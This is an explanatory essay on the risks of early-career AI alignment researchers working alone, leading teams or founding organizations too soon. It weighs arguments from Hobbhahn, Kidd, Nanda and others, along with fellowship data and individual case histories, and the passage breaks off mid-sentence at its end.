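# The risks of making early-career alignment researchers independent too soon

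## What does it mean for an alignment researcher to become independent?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. It is part of AI safety, a wider field that also covers security, government policy and the misuse of AI. Alignment researchers work at AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, in university groups, at nonprofits such as Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, and in government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Others, usually called independent researchers, have no employer or university group and live on grants or savings.

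According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand did by 2025. So nearly everyone in the field arrived within those eight years, and many are early-career, meaning that they have a few years of research experience at most and have led little or no research, whatever their age. Far fewer can work as research leads, who choose research questions, set a direction and supervise others in pursuing it.

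Funders and training programs have responded with grants, fellowships and incubators meant to turn people into research leads or founders. Some of these efforts encourage newcomers to work independently. Whether that is wise depends a good deal on what the newcomer takes over and from whom.

### From fellow to founder

Newcomers often enter alignment research through a fellowship such as MATS, which grew out of a part-time project by Stanford students. In a post for applicants, MATS (2026) says it has supported more than 500 researchers since late 2021. The program page for the *Autumn 2026* round describes ten weeks of full-time research in Berkeley or London, with at least an hour a week of a mentor's time. Research managers also meet most fellows weekly to help with strategy and get stalled projects moving.

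Mentors control much of the direction of MATS fellows' projects, though MATS calls the projects independent. In the group run by Anthropic researchers, fellows hear project pitches, may pitch their own, and then work under a primary mentor who makes the main decisions at key milestones. Two other mentors, who build cybersecurity benchmarks, assign the direction and let the fellow decide how to pursue it. A biosecurity mentor gives fellows wide latitude to choose a project but must agree that it is useful and viable. In each case, the fellow does real research, but someone more experienced is responsible for judging whether the question is worth studying. About three quarters of fellows then continue for another six to twelve months, during which MATS expects them to work with high autonomy, though mentors stay involved.

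A research lead has to judge, without help, which problems and approaches are worth the time. This judgment, called research taste, develops slowly. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, explains in *My Research Process* that how fast people learn depends on how fast they get feedback, and feedback on the choice of a project comes very late. A mentor can provide it sooner. Nanda advises juniors to predict their mentor's answer before hearing it, so that they can test their judgment in every conversation, months before the project's results come in.

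The lead also judges results, deciding whether a finding is real and when to abandon a line of work that has already taken half a year. The lead manages people too, which is a separate skill from research, so a good researcher may be poor at it and a middling one very good.

A researcher who founds an organization must also raise money, hire, sign contracts, make sure salaries arrive on time, and answer to funders, a board and staff for whatever the organization does. In a reply to *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), an essay by MATS co-executive director Ryan Kidd, Nanda argued that founders must constantly judge what is best, have no mentor to defer to, and often get no clear signal when they are wrong.

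After the winter 2023–24 program, MATS asked mentors what their fellows could do next. Mentors thought 77% of the fellows they evaluated could produce a paper for a top conference, 41% might be hired by a safety team, and 16% could found an organization within a year. These are forecasts by people who had known the fellows for a few months, and "could found" leaves open whether the organization would be any good. Even so, mentors evidently did not treat the ability to write a publishable paper as a sign that a fellow was ready to run an organization. About a tenth of MATS alumni have gone on to co-found organizations or research teams, including Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior.

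### Three forms of independence

Independence here means responsibility for one's own research direction without a supervisor. People reach it in three quite different ways.

The simplest form of independence is working alone. An independent researcher with a grant chooses the question, judges the results, and has nobody to manage and little to administer. But they also have no colleague nearby to point out early on that somebody has already tried their idea. The word "independent" causes some confusion. OpenAI (2026), for instance, announced a fellowship for external researchers, running from September 2026 to February 2027, to support "independent safety and alignment research". Here, "independent" means that the researchers come from outside the company, regardless of how much guidance they get.

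A second way to become independent is to lead a team inside an institution. The lead sets the direction and supervises others, while the institution pays the salaries, handles the legal work and employs somebody who can step in if the team is in trouble. Resolution, an alignment research nonprofit, has such posts, called Research Program Leads. Its co-founder Alex Holness-Tofts also mentors at MATS, and the MATS page for his stream lists a management playbook for researchers new to leading teams as a possible project. Resolution evidently expects some of its leads to be first-time managers.

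The third way is to found an organization, which means taking responsibility for the research direction, the people and the money all at once. Several efforts to create new leads aim at this directly. MATS's *Founding & Field-Building* track, new in 2026, is based on the claim that there are more promising ideas than "general managers" to champion them. Fellows spend the program building and launching something, and the amount of supervision varies a lot. One mentor offers at least two half-hour meetings a week. The investment group Halcyon schedules 45 minutes every other week, with extra meetings on request, and gives fellows who are building organizations full freedom over their projects.

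Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, runs the *Navigators Incubator*, which pays people for six months to two years to study a problem and develop a plan for it, ideally one that could grow to $10 million or more. Coefficient Giving hopes participants will then start a nonprofit, start a team inside an existing organization, or take a job at one. For the first cohort, on AI security, it seeks people with backgrounds such as national-security cybersecurity or work at a leading AI company, so a participant may be new to leading AI safety work without being early in their career.

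These differences matter because a newly independent person can face three separate problems: inexperience, isolation and lack of oversight. A researcher with twenty years of experience who works alone in a small town is isolated but not inexperienced. A first-time team lead at an AI company is inexperienced but has colleagues and a boss. Two seasoned founders with a board made up of their friends have experience and company, but nobody who will check them. A young founder's project may fail for reasons that have little to do with youth, even though youth is the most obvious explanation.

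### How short is the field of research leads?

The most direct recent evidence comes from interviews that John Teichman of MATS conducted in the last quarter of 2025 with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders across AI safety. They described a self-reinforcing bottleneck. A senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of juniors before the mentoring gets worse. Organizations short of senior people therefore cannot train new hires, so they hire people who need almost no training, and they look for candidates who have worked directly with someone they trust. A junior who might be excellent after a year of close supervision has trouble finding a supervisor.

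These interviews mix two shortages. The first is of supervisors, which organizations feel now. The second is of people who can originate a research agenda, meaning a connected set of questions and methods that can occupy several people for years. Current demand favors researchers who quickly run experiments on existing agendas, but most of the technical organizations interviewed expect people who create new research paradigms to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine execution. The two shortages concern somewhat different people, since a patient supervisor on an established agenda need not be able to originate one. Some of the larger organizations had room to take on more people, but internal headcount rules, rather than either shortage, stopped them.

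Teichman calls the work a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study, and it is best read that way. He doesn't report the number of vacancies or the ratio of juniors to supervisors. MATS chose the organizations and raises money to train researchers, so a finding that the field needs more training serves its interests. When a reader asked how well the 2024 edition's predictions had held up, MATS answered that it had not explicitly assessed them.

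A broader review, Weronika Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (spring 2026), is more cautious. It draws on everything she could find from roughly the previous three years on hiring and training in the field. The supply of juniors is large. Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026, in a field that 80,000 Hours put at just over a thousand full-time workers the year before. She agrees that senior researchers able to mentor them are scarce, but she found no systematic data on whether leaders and founders are too. She suspects that the field needs more leaders, but writes that she had "not found any solid evidence of AI safety having too few" founders. She guesses that the number of new organizations each year is in the low tens, and has no figures on how many survive.

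Zurek also explains why a shortage of leaders could exist without showing up as vacancies. When a director leaves and no successor can be found, a researcher may fill the post out of duty. 80,000 Hours similarly reports that the field has many early-career people and few seasoned managers, so experienced staff sometimes end up managing because somebody has to.

The interviews and the review should not be counted as two independent findings. Zurek relies heavily on Teichman for her conclusion about senior researchers, and warns that, outside the part on grantmaking, her review depends on material from MATS and Kidd.

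The most quoted numbers also come from MATS. Kidd reports in his essay that applications to mentor at MATS grow 2.2-fold a year and applications to be a fellow 1.8-fold, while "deployed research talent" grows only 1.25-fold. At those rates, mentor applications would increase more than tenfold in three years and fellow applications almost sixfold, while the number of deployed researchers would not quite double. Kidd concludes that training programs and founders are the main constraint on the field's growth, and the case for backing people early starts from that conclusion.

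The figures support less than that. Applications measure interest, and the same person can apply several times. Kidd does not spell out who counts as deployed. The fastest-growing number also seems to count against a shortage of supervisors, because it shows that offers to supervise are growing faster than requests for supervision. In replies under the essay, Kidd added that MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 and 27% of those who applied for winter 2026. Most of those rejected may not have been good enough to lead fellows, which would fit the shortage. MATS may instead have lacked the desks and money to take good ones, which would mean there was no shortage of leads. The percentages don't show which explanation is right. Kidd calls the essay "a lot of hot takes" and declares a conflict of interest as the head of an organization that stands to gain.

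There is probably a shortage of experienced supervisors, since employers keep describing one and a field that grew this fast could hardly avoid it, but nobody has measured its size. A shortage of founders is also plausible, but this is a guess. When MATS (2026) announced its autumn round, it said it was moving to three fellowships a year, which will add trained juniors well before it adds people able to lead them.

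### When is independence premature?

Independence is premature if the same person would have achieved more, or done less harm, after more supervised work. The definition includes harm because a founder who mismanages a staff of eight can waste a year of each person's work, and counting the organization's papers would not measure that loss.

Whether someone becomes independent too soon depends on how the same person would have fared by waiting, so an organization's success or failure alone doesn't show whether its founder's timing was right. Experienced founders also fail, so a founder who failed might have failed three years later too. One who succeeded might have done better after two more years under a good research lead.

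The definition also doesn't depend on whether supervised work was available. Kidd gives an acceptance rate of 4.3% for MATS fellows in summer 2025, down from 33% three years earlier. Someone rejected by every program may start alone, be premature by this definition, and still have chosen their best option. A start can also be premature for the person but good for the field, if the problem is urgent and nobody else will work on it. Whether a start is premature is therefore a separate question from whether the person should wait.

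It is hard to tell whether someone became independent too soon, because no one can observe how the same person would have done by waiting. Comparing people who became independent early with people who waited is unreliable because the two groups differ from the start. Some of those who went early are unusually able or well connected, which makes early independence look better than it is. Others went alone because no one would hire them, which makes it look worse. Without knowing the mix, researchers can't tell which way the comparison is biased. Failures are also harder to find than successes, since an organization that thrives has a website and a list of papers, while a researcher who returns to a software job after a year on a grant may leave no public trace.

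Those deciding whether a researcher is ready for independence also have little evidence to use. Some of the organizations Teichman interviewed said that three months is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who executes well only under close supervision, yet many of these judgments rest on a fellowship of about that length. A funder could get better evidence by taking applicants it rates about equally, randomly assigning each to either a grant to start now or a supervised post first, and following both groups for several years. Because the number of new organizations is perhaps in the low tens a year, a clear answer would take a long time.

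## What is the case for backing people early?

Marius Hobbhahn made the fullest case in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023). He had recently founded Apollo Research, which had far more good applicants than positions, and he warned readers that he was biased.

Hobbhahn starts with a concession. Normally, he writes, it is much smarter to join an existing organization, get mentorship and help it grow from within than to start a new one. Even in 2023, he thought people who already worked at a safety organization should stay there in nearly all circumstances. But he didn't think the field as a whole was in a normal situation, for five reasons:

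1. Many more people could contribute than existing organizations have room for.
2. Existing organizations cannot grow fast enough to take these people in.
3. A failed organization costs little, because many of its staff would otherwise have done no safety work.
4. People can learn to lead research by leading it.
5. Nobody can predict well who will have the most impact, so it is better to spread bets widely.

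He therefore asked funders to offer small groups a "starter package". He suggests $100,000 to $300,000 per person for up to five people for about a year, covering salaries, computing, an office and equipment. Elsewhere he suggests $250,000 to $500,000 for five people for six months, which is $100,000 to $200,000 per person per year. The group wouldn't need an original agenda. While it learned, it could repeat or extend other people's experiments, or ask established organizations for spare projects. If things didn't work out, it would disband with no hard feelings. Ajeya Cotra replied for Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, that it set a higher bar for funding someone to start an organization than for funding the same person's training.

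These arguments for backing people early don't support having them work alone. Hobbhahn thinks independent research suits a small number of people for a short time, because almost nobody with a family or work experience will take the risk, and many people strongly prefer a team. Five newcomers who form a group are no longer isolated, but they are still inexperienced, and whether anyone oversees them depends on who funds them.

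### More capable people than places

Hobbhahn guesses that there are 2 to 20 times as many people who could contribute as there are places for them. The low figure is for people who could do useful work within a month of starting a job, and the high one is for those who could do so within half a year with decent mentorship. He has no solid method for either number, and bases them on Apollo's applications, whom other employers and training programs reject, and conversations with people who hire.

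The higher figure depends on having experienced supervisors, whom employers say they lack and a new group of novices can't provide. Such groups could give work to the people counted in the 2, but most of those counted in the 20 would still lack a mentor. Hobbhahn replies that every senior researcher was once junior, and that plenty of fairly junior people would already mentor well, some because they managed staff in other industries. This is plausible if the new mentors get some help. Kairos (2026), a nonprofit that runs a large research training program called SPAR, plans to hire research managers to support its newer and less experienced mentors.

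A reply to Hobbhahn on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field argues in public, gives an example of the surplus. The commenter was a data scientist who had led a team, had spent a year and a half on independent alignment research, and had applied to many safety organizations without success. They were sick of working without colleagues and were thinking of taking a part-time job in ordinary machine learning just to have a team again. A later note says that the post had connected them with a good position, which solved the problem. So at least one experienced person was shut out in 2023.

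There are still more applicants than places. SPAR received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and Kairos expects to accept well over 500. Many of the extra applications are weak, but the number of strong ones rose too. In 2026, however, Kairos concluded that the field's largest gap had shifted from researchers to generalists, who run programs and projects. A grant that lets five more junior researchers start a group does little to fill that gap.

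### Can existing employers grow fast enough?

The case for backing people early depends on how large the field ought to be. Hobbhahn used the Manhattan Project, with 130,000 people, and the Apollo program, with 400,000, as guides to how hard alignment might be. He assumed that 100 to 500 people were working on alignment full time, so by his estimate the field had to grow about a thousandfold. Because he expected AI to transform the world by 2033 or earlier, he wanted the field to grow tenfold every two years.

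He rightly calls this part speculative. Most of the Manhattan Project's workers built and ran plants, so its headcount is a poor guide to how many researchers a scientific problem needs. But even a much smaller target would be reason to worry, because at the 25% annual growth Kidd reports for deployed researchers, a tenfold increase takes about ten years.

In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Ben West wrote that most people capable of founding an organization could also be middle or senior managers at an existing one, and he guessed that they would do more good there. Hobbhahn answered that such a person could build a team faster in a new organization, and might have an agenda that no existing one wanted. West doubted the point about speed because large and small companies usually grow by similar percentages, so an organization of 200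 that grows by 10% adds 20 people while an organization of ten adds one.

Safety organizations might not follow that pattern. One commenter on LessWrong initially shared West's view but changed their mind after talking to people at several of these organizations. Larger groups are harder to manage and slower to change direction, and one team's mistakes hurt the reputation of the others. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Shay Ben Moshe added that many people live in countries with no safety organization and can't or won't move.

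The same objection came up under Kidd's essay two years later. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, wrote that anyone who merely wants the field to grow should go to a big organization such as Anthropic or DeepMind, which can absorb many people. His point was that growth alone is no argument for starting new organizations. He wasn't advising people to join the big ones, because he thinks the consequences would often be quite bad. Kidd values safety work at the large companies, but he believes a great founder does more by starting a new research organization or training program. He may well be right about great founders, but a funder looking at a 24-year-old with one paper doesn't know yet whether they are one.

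Jobs and money were much scarcer when Hobbhahn wrote. In September 2023 Thomas Kwa reported that the Center for AI Safety was not hiring because it lacked funds, that the research nonprofit FAR could hire only one engineer in the coming months, and that fewer than half of that round's MATS fellows had received funding for independent research. He later added that he was no longer sure this was a funding bottleneck, since the value of the organizations was uncertain. Hobbhahn thought the field was nowhere near meeting his modest hope that half of MATS fellows would find jobs immediately after the program.

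In late 2025, Kidd estimated that about 80% of MATS alumni were working on AI safety. His figure counts alumni at any point after the program, so it doesn't directly test Hobbhahn's hope, but it would be surprising if good newcomers had nowhere to go. In 2026 Coefficient Giving gave Kairos $50 million for two years, and Kairos grew from three staff in January to twelve later that year. The claim that existing organizations can't grow is now much weaker, at least for people who can get into a program like MATS.

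### Learning to lead by leading

Hobbhahn says he knows lots of people who have never led research but whom he would judge competent to run an agenda for three to ten people. He thinks they would make many mistakes at first and grow into the job. He considers not trying strictly worse than trying and failing.

People learn by doing only if they can see how well they did, and as Nanda told Kidd, founders often can't. A first-time manager who treats people badly may find out within months, because staff complain or leave, but a research lead who picks the wrong problem may not find out for years. Unlike an ordinary startup, a safety nonprofit has no customers who can stop paying, and another commenter on Kidd's essay pointed out that its feedback comes mainly from funders, the big AI companies and prestige in the Bay Area. A lead can do well by all these measures with work that helps nobody.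 So people who lead for a few years will probably learn management sooner than research taste.

Nanda generally recommends getting some experience in the field before founding an organization, even one that works within an existing agenda. He thinks most attempts to found organizations in his own area, interpretability, are doomed. He struggled to think of an organization that had gone well without at least one highly experienced co-founder, though another reader challenged this with the example of Apollo.

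Kidd answered with Nanda's own career. Nanda had relatively few papers and little mentoring experience when Kidd first asked him to mentor at MATS, and Kidd now considers him one of the most impactful mentors in the field. This is a good example of backing somebody early, but Kidd chose it because it turned out well. Nanda was also mentoring inside a program that recruited the fellows and handled the administration, which is very different from running an organization.

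Kidd then narrowed his claim. He agreed that strong researchers should found research organizations, and applied the idea of learning on the job mainly to training programs, advocacy and products. This brings him much closer to Nanda on alignment research than the tone of the exchange suggests. They still differ on how many doomed attempts are acceptable. Kidd thinks a working startup scene has many small groups starting up, most of which fail.

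### The multiplier argument

Kidd's main argument is that the founder of a research group or training program adds more to the field than a single researcher does, because the founder creates posts for many people and brings in some who would not otherwise have joined. Kidd talks of growing the field 10- to 100-fold in eight years, which is far faster than it is growing now.

Kidd believes the field discourages people from founding organizations. Researchers tend to get more status, better pay and easier access to advisers than founders do. People who worry about AI also tend to be skeptical, cautious and fond of theory, a temperament that doesn't suit charming investors and launching products. So he wants podcasts and careers advisers to give founders more attention, and funders to invite proposals for new organizations.

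Kidd declares an interest as head of MATS, and since 2025 he has also advised Halcyon Futures, an incubator he singles out for praise in the thread. Nanda doubts that founders lack status, at least once their organization has some momentum. Kidd also says he wasn't mainly trying to encourage junior people. A reader can accept everything he writes about the value of founders and still want them to be experienced.

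The sharpest reply came from a commenter whom Kidd calls Jeremy, who argued that multiplier effects are hard to get and easy to overestimate because people switch from the real problem to an easier one that doesn't matter. He accused MATS of doing this by dropping mentors who worked on the hard problems. Kidd said this referred to two mentors and that a committee of experts had informed the decision. Jeremy then withdrew much of his criticism, calling his comment low-effort and MATS the most impressively well-run organization he had come across. But he stood by his general point, and thought founders of new organizations were particularly prone to switching to easier problems.

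From 2018 to 2020, Adam Scholl helped the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organizations, recruit people at workshops, largely because he was excited about multiplier effects. The participant he most clearly influenced arrived with little interest in AI safety and left intending to work on it. A few months later, that person quit their job to help make OpenAI's models more capable, and they were still doing so when Scholl wrote about it. He guesses that the workshops did more good than harm, but he argues that recruiters make large bets on very little information, because a few conversations can redirect a career and the recruiter has almost no say in where it goes next.

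Kidd replied that only about 2% of MATS alumni work on capabilities at the leading AI companies. That is reassuring, although many more work on safety at for-profit companies, and people disagree about whether that helps. Scholl's worry applies more to workshops and short programs than to research organizations, whose founders see their staff every day and can change what they work on. Jeremy's worry does apply to those organizations. If a founder with poor research taste picks a useless question, everyone they hire will work on it, so the multiplier increases the loss from a bad question by the same factor as the value of a good one.

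### Spreading bets

Some people told Hobbhahn that a few exceptional researchers produce most of the value and already get jobs. He answered that nobody knows in advance who the exceptional people are, and that they get more done with a team around them. He also argued that a skewed distribution doesn't determine where to stop hiring, since the same argument could justify a field of 500 people or of 10,000.

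Kidd's thread incidentally offers some evidence that people in the field are hard to judge. Kidd is confident that MATS fellows have become technically stronger, based on mentors' ratings, a coding test and the jobs fellows get. Habryka finds it obvious that the median fellow has become worse, and says that half of the fellows can't explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. Someone who was a fellow in both the fourth and eighth programs guessed that quality had slipped slightly, though the earlier group also had more very weak people. Part of the dispute is over what to measure, because mentors mostly want people who can run experiments and Habryka wants people who understand the strategic problem. If close observers can't agree on whether hundreds of fellows got better or worse, it seems unlikely that they can pick out the handful who will lead well.

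That supports Hobbhahn's premise, but his conclusion that funders should back more people also requires an assumption about how much harm a bad bet can do. Hits-based giving, like venture capital, accepts many failures for the sake of a few huge successes. Venture capitalists can do this because they can't lose more than they invest. Cleo, another commenter on Kidd's essay, argued that AI safety is different because an organization that makes AI more dangerous can do damage far greater than the size of its grant, so a collection of bold, unrelated bets may not come out ahead.

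Kidd thinks most safety startups would find it hard to do much harm, since so much effort already goes into making AI more capable. He makes exceptions for a new frontier AI company and for a toxic advocacy group. Habryka worries because he expects that young people urged to "start an org" will by default build training tasks for AI models and sell them to the big companies, with safety as a loose justification. Kidd knew of only two such startups that had come out of the safety world, compared with about 150 organizations that promote safety. Habryka replied that the business had only recently become very profitable, and he offered to bet that many more would follow within one or two years.

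Kidd is probably right that disaster is unlikely for a small research group with a starter grant. Hobbhahn argued in 2023 that an organization with less than about $50 million couldn't train a model near the frontier. The more likely bad result is a year or two of work that nobody uses.

### Does early support pay off quickly?

When Kairos started in mid-2024, its founders worried that early-career people would take too long to become useful if powerful AI arrived soon. They estimated that the best people they supported would need one to three years. Kairos now estimates five to nine months, so it has decided to support more early-career people.

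The estimate covers only the people Kairos considers most promising, which might mean the top 10% of SPAR participants and the top 30% in its program for student organizers. Kairos thinks the main cause is that people feel more urgency. More of them now drop out of university to work on AI safety, or leave well-paid jobs to retrain quickly. This shows that people are starting sooner, but not that they do good work once they start. Someone who leaves university after two years to do alignment research may even be becoming independent too soon.

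Kairos has also identified around 80 people who took full-time roles at core AI safety organizations after going through its programs. It concedes that it is hard to know how many would have done so anyway, but believes it made the difference for a large fraction. Since these people joined organizations, often after a period with a SPAR mentor, they are evidence for helping newcomers early but not for making them independent. Kairos also plans an incubator for early 2027, but it is for non-technical projects and for founders who already know the field well.

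If anything, the argument from urgency is weaker because newcomers can contribute sooner on an existing team. Suppose a promising newcomer can be useful there within nine months but needs several years to become a good research lead. Someone who expects powerful AI soon then has a strong reason to put the newcomer on the team.

### What a failure costs

Hobbhahn's whole case depends on the claim that little is lost when an attempt fails, and this is the claim that has weakened most since 2023. How much is lost depends on what the people involved would have done otherwise.

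Suppose a new organization has ten staff who, on average, produce 40% of what they would at an established employer, because some new organizations fail and others struggle. If none of the ten could have got a job at an established employer, the field gains the work of four people. If five of them could have, the field gains the work of four but loses the work of five. In general, the new organization is worth having only if its relative productivity is higher than the share of its staff who would have got a job at an established employer. In 2023 Hobbhahn could reasonably assume that this share was small.

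A good reply on Hobbhahn's behalf is that if an established employer has many equally good applicants, someone else takes the job that the new organization's recruit turned down, and the field loses nothing. Junior posts still attract many such applicants, but far fewer people can supervise others or originate an agenda. The field therefore loses little when a new organization hires another junior researcher, but a lot when it takes up three years of someone who would have become a very good research lead under supervision. Founders are more likely than most to have that potential.

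Founding an organization early can also mean giving up training. Hobbhahn says that in the worst case, a failed organization leaves its people with new skills and some leadership experience. That was a fair way to judge the outcome for a rejected applicant in 2023, because nobody was offering to train them. But most MATS fellows can now stay on under a mentor. Founders instead get experience of fundraising, hiring and payroll, which is useful to a future director but much less useful to someone who mainly needs to learn which research questions are worth asking.

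Hobbhahn expects people from failed organizations to find work at others, as happens with ordinary startups. That is probably true of an engineer with a year's work to show. The founder is at greater risk, since in a small field the next funder or employer will know what happened, and the founder may have done the least research of anyone on the team. One commenter on LessWrong listed "mental health spirals" and feuds between organizations among the dangers of having many independent groups, and preferred to place new teams inside established organizations. The commenter gave no cases, so the comment is a reason to look for them but doesn't show that such harm is common.

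Finally, a weak founder may take a position that somebody better could have filled. A funder that already supports one training program in a city will hesitate to pay for a second, and juniors who join a poor research lead learn poor habits. Kidd isn't worried about duplication. He counts only three or four decent-sized organizations that evaluate AI systems for safety, and would be glad to see the number double. That is reasonable for evaluations, since several groups can usefully test the same model for different dangers. It is less convincing for a university's only AI safety group, because a second one would compete for the same few students.

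The damage from a badly filled position depends mostly on how long it lasts. A trial group that disbands after six months, as Hobbhahn proposed, holds its position only briefly. An organization with a name, eight employees and a funder who is reluctant to pull out can carry on for years without anyone recording it as a failure. Nanda warned about this outcome too. He thinks a founder who gets the hard questions wrong will quite likely end up running a mediocre organization.

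## What happens to a researcher who works alone?

A researcher working alone has nobody to notice when a project is going wrong, and alignment projects tend to fail slowly and without obvious signs. This is a drawback of funding individuals, which otherwise looks like a cheap way to find out who is good, because a solo researcher on a grant, unlike a founder, risks little beyond their own time and one salary.

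### How isolation damages a project

In a research group, a newcomer usually has to describe an idea to somebody before spending months on it, and that conversation stops many bad ideas, but someone working alone can start without it. People who work with new alignment researchers say that newcomers often begin projects of three months or more without a clear account of how the result would help. Others set out to improve their machine learning skills for a purpose and then lose sight of it. John Wentworth, who has worked independently on alignment since 2019, writes in his 2021 guide *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* that the most common mistake people make when they first try to enter the field is probably to have no model of its main bottlenecks or of how their work would address them.

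A researcher who works alone also tends to find errors late. Suppose a scoring script has a bug that makes a new method look better than it is. If a colleague runs the code in the second week and finds the bug, they lose a few days. Without a colleague, the researcher may build on the false result for five months, until a reader tries to repeat it, if any reader does. Wentworth says that experienced researchers ignore most posts they don't find promising, partly because explaining the problem takes work and partly because there are too many posts. So when nobody responds, the writer can't tell whether the idea has a fatal flaw or nobody read past the title. He adds that people are much more likely to give an opinion if asked directly.

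People who work independently for long risk becoming detached from their field's actual concerns. Daniel Eth called this the largest pitfall of such work when he explained a grant by the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays many individuals to do research. His explanation is quoted on an Effective Altruism Forum page about *Independent research*. He also named a general lack of feedback, which harms both the current project and the researcher's skills. He thought the grantee had avoided the first pitfall, but that her work got less attention than its quality deserved because no organization or network was passing it around. He recommended that she share more unfinished work.

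Marius Hobbhahn, who once did independent research alongside his PhD, has described how he thinks a solo grant goes by default. A researcher proposes a plausible idea, wins the grant and makes some progress. Obstacles turn up, so the researcher narrows the project, then narrows it again to a small part of the original question. As the grant ends, the researcher publishes something unfinished, receives some kind words for the effort, feels dissatisfied and moves on to other things.

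Anyone who wants to continue must now persuade a funder. Wentworth summarizes a rough model of what usually wins a grant for alignment research, which comes from Oliver Habryka, who helped manage the Long-Term Future Fund. Applicants can write an application that clearly shows they understand the problem and have a real strategy, supply a reference from someone the fund's managers trust, or point to writing online that shows the same understanding. Wentworth expects these managers to look very unkindly on attempts to sound prestigious, but the process still favors people who present their thinking well. Someone who spent six months discovering that their idea fails may have less to show than someone who spent that time writing appealing posts about an untested idea.

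The researcher's judgment may stop improving too. Neel Nanda suggests training it by predicting a mentor's answer before hearing it, which a researcher without a mentor can't do. When a project fails, they also have to work out alone whether the question was bad, the execution was bad or they were unlucky, and if they guess wrong they will probably repeat the mistake. General advice doesn't help much, because newcomers can read too much or too little before they start, and only someone who knows them can tell which.

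Working alone at least forces researchers to ask what their work is for. Newcomers who instead take over a senior researcher's agenda often never work out why it would help with alignment as a whole, and they rarely challenge the ideas of established figures.

### Richard Möhn's four years

Richard Möhn described his attempt to work on AI alignment in *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020). He lived in Kagoshima, in southern Japan, and had finished a bachelor's degree in computer science in 2014. In April 2016 he became a research student at the local university, where he experimented with interrupting programs that learn by trial and error. He also spent much of that year trying to get a job or internship at an alignment organization. From 2017 he supported himself with part-time work. He began programming a planning algorithm, hoping it would lead the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a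 nonprofit that supports safety research, to hire him. In 2018 he applied to Ought, a research nonprofit. It turned him down, but he improved one of its programs anyway.

Möhn's best chance came when Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later founded the Alignment Research Center, paid for nine months of his work between January 2019 and January 2020. Möhn wrote a program based on one of Christiano's ideas, drew up 23 possible projects, picked one, studied the basics of machine learning for the third time, and ran experiments. By his own account, the results weren't obviously good enough for Christiano to keep funding him. The Long-Term Future Fund and a second fund then rejected him. AI Safety Camp, a program in which teams of newcomers do research, accepted him for its 2020 camp in Toronto and chose his proposal for one of the teams. But he couldn't find money to live on from March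 through May, and he gave up in March.

He had spent four years on this, nine months of them funded. He spent much of the remaining time on projects meant to impress a particular employer. Each was in a different area, so he was "starting from scratch" every time, as he later put it. He also dawdled, and didn't notice until the end of 2019. A supervisor would probably have spotted both problems within months.

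Möhn kept revising his explanation of what went wrong. His original post put funding first, because funding enables everything else. Two weeks later he added that his biggest strategic mistake was probably trying to produce results and get hired from the beginning, when he should have spent 2016 to 2018 learning machine learning. By December he thought that doing projects might have been fine if he had kept to one area, perhaps programming languages, which already interested him. The following May he added that he should also have kept building relationships with researchers in that area. An adviser could have raised any of these points in 2016, though acting on them might not have been enough.

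Inexperience and isolation both contributed, and each made the other worse. Möhn knew less mathematics and machine learning than most young people in the field. He also lived far from anyone who could tell him which gaps mattered, and for family reasons he didn't want to move. His funder stopped paying when the results disappointed, so lack of oversight wasn't the problem. He had been looking for a job at a research organization from the start, but he knew of none that would hire him remotely.

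He insists that people treated him well, and he later coordinated applications for another AI Safety Camp. But he wrote that research "always leaves me full of doubt", and he was looking forward to going back to software, where he could tell whether something worked.

### Who can afford to work alone

Möhn settled on $5,000 a month, which he says sounds like a lot to a student but not to a software developer. He had to pay his own social insurance and save for periods without a grant, and doing his accounts and taxes took time he would otherwise have spent on research. A researcher on a six-month grant starts looking for the next one soon after starting work, and so has good reason to prefer a question that will yield something visible by the fifth month.

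Researchers usually also go unpaid for a while before their first grant. Wentworth left his job as a data scientist in late 2018 and received his first grant in late 2019. He thinks someone with his background who knew from the start what they wanted to do would need only a few months, and he advises newcomers to start writing while they still have a job. Many people with children or debts can't afford even a few months without pay. Researchers who live far from the main research centers must also pay for travel to meet potential collaborators, and Möhn missed the best opportunities to meet them.

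The people best equipped to work without a supervisor have usually spent years learning a technical field, and by then many have families and salaries to protect. A 23-year-old with no dependents can more easily risk an unsteady income but needs supervision more. Wentworth wrote in 2021 that the field had mostly recruited very young people, partly because they would work for very little. He thought grants had become large enough to change this, and that a postdoctoral researcher or adjunct professor could often earn more by doing alignment research independently. Better pay removes part of the obstacle, but it doesn't make the income steadier.

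### The case for independence

Wentworth himself did very well. At 29 he expected to earn about $90,000 that year, chose his own research agenda, and spent about a day on each grant application. His first grant arrived around the time Möhn's funding was running out.

He argues that researchers lack both solutions to alignment and the right way of framing the problem. He compares them to people who studied light before Newton, each of whom had to build the subject from its foundations. He thinks such a field needs people who aren't committed to the strategies of senior researchers and existing organizations. If he is right, guidance can do harm, because a supervisor who steers a newcomer away from a strange idea may be wrong about it.

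This is more convincing for the theoretical work Wentworth does than for experiments on existing AI systems, where methods are better established and an experienced colleague can quickly say that a test won't measure what its designer wants. He also wrote mostly for people who already had the technical skills they needed, which he thought probably meant a graduate-level education, though not necessarily a degree. He thought they should draw on knowledge that others in the field lack, as he drew on economics and systems biology. Wentworth never went to graduate school and had led no alignment research when he began, so he was early-career by the definition used here, but he was unusually well prepared.

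He wasn't very isolated either. He published most of his work on LessWrong, and he tells newcomers to explain their reasoning in public and ask for comments. Later he trained about a dozen people through MATS. He considered the biggest success of that summer to be faster progress toward a mature understanding of alignment.

Hobbhahn found something paradoxical in the whole idea. Anyone who can construct a good research agenda is someone an organization would like to hire, and anyone who can't is unlikely to do good research alone. He nevertheless saw several situations in which independence makes sense:

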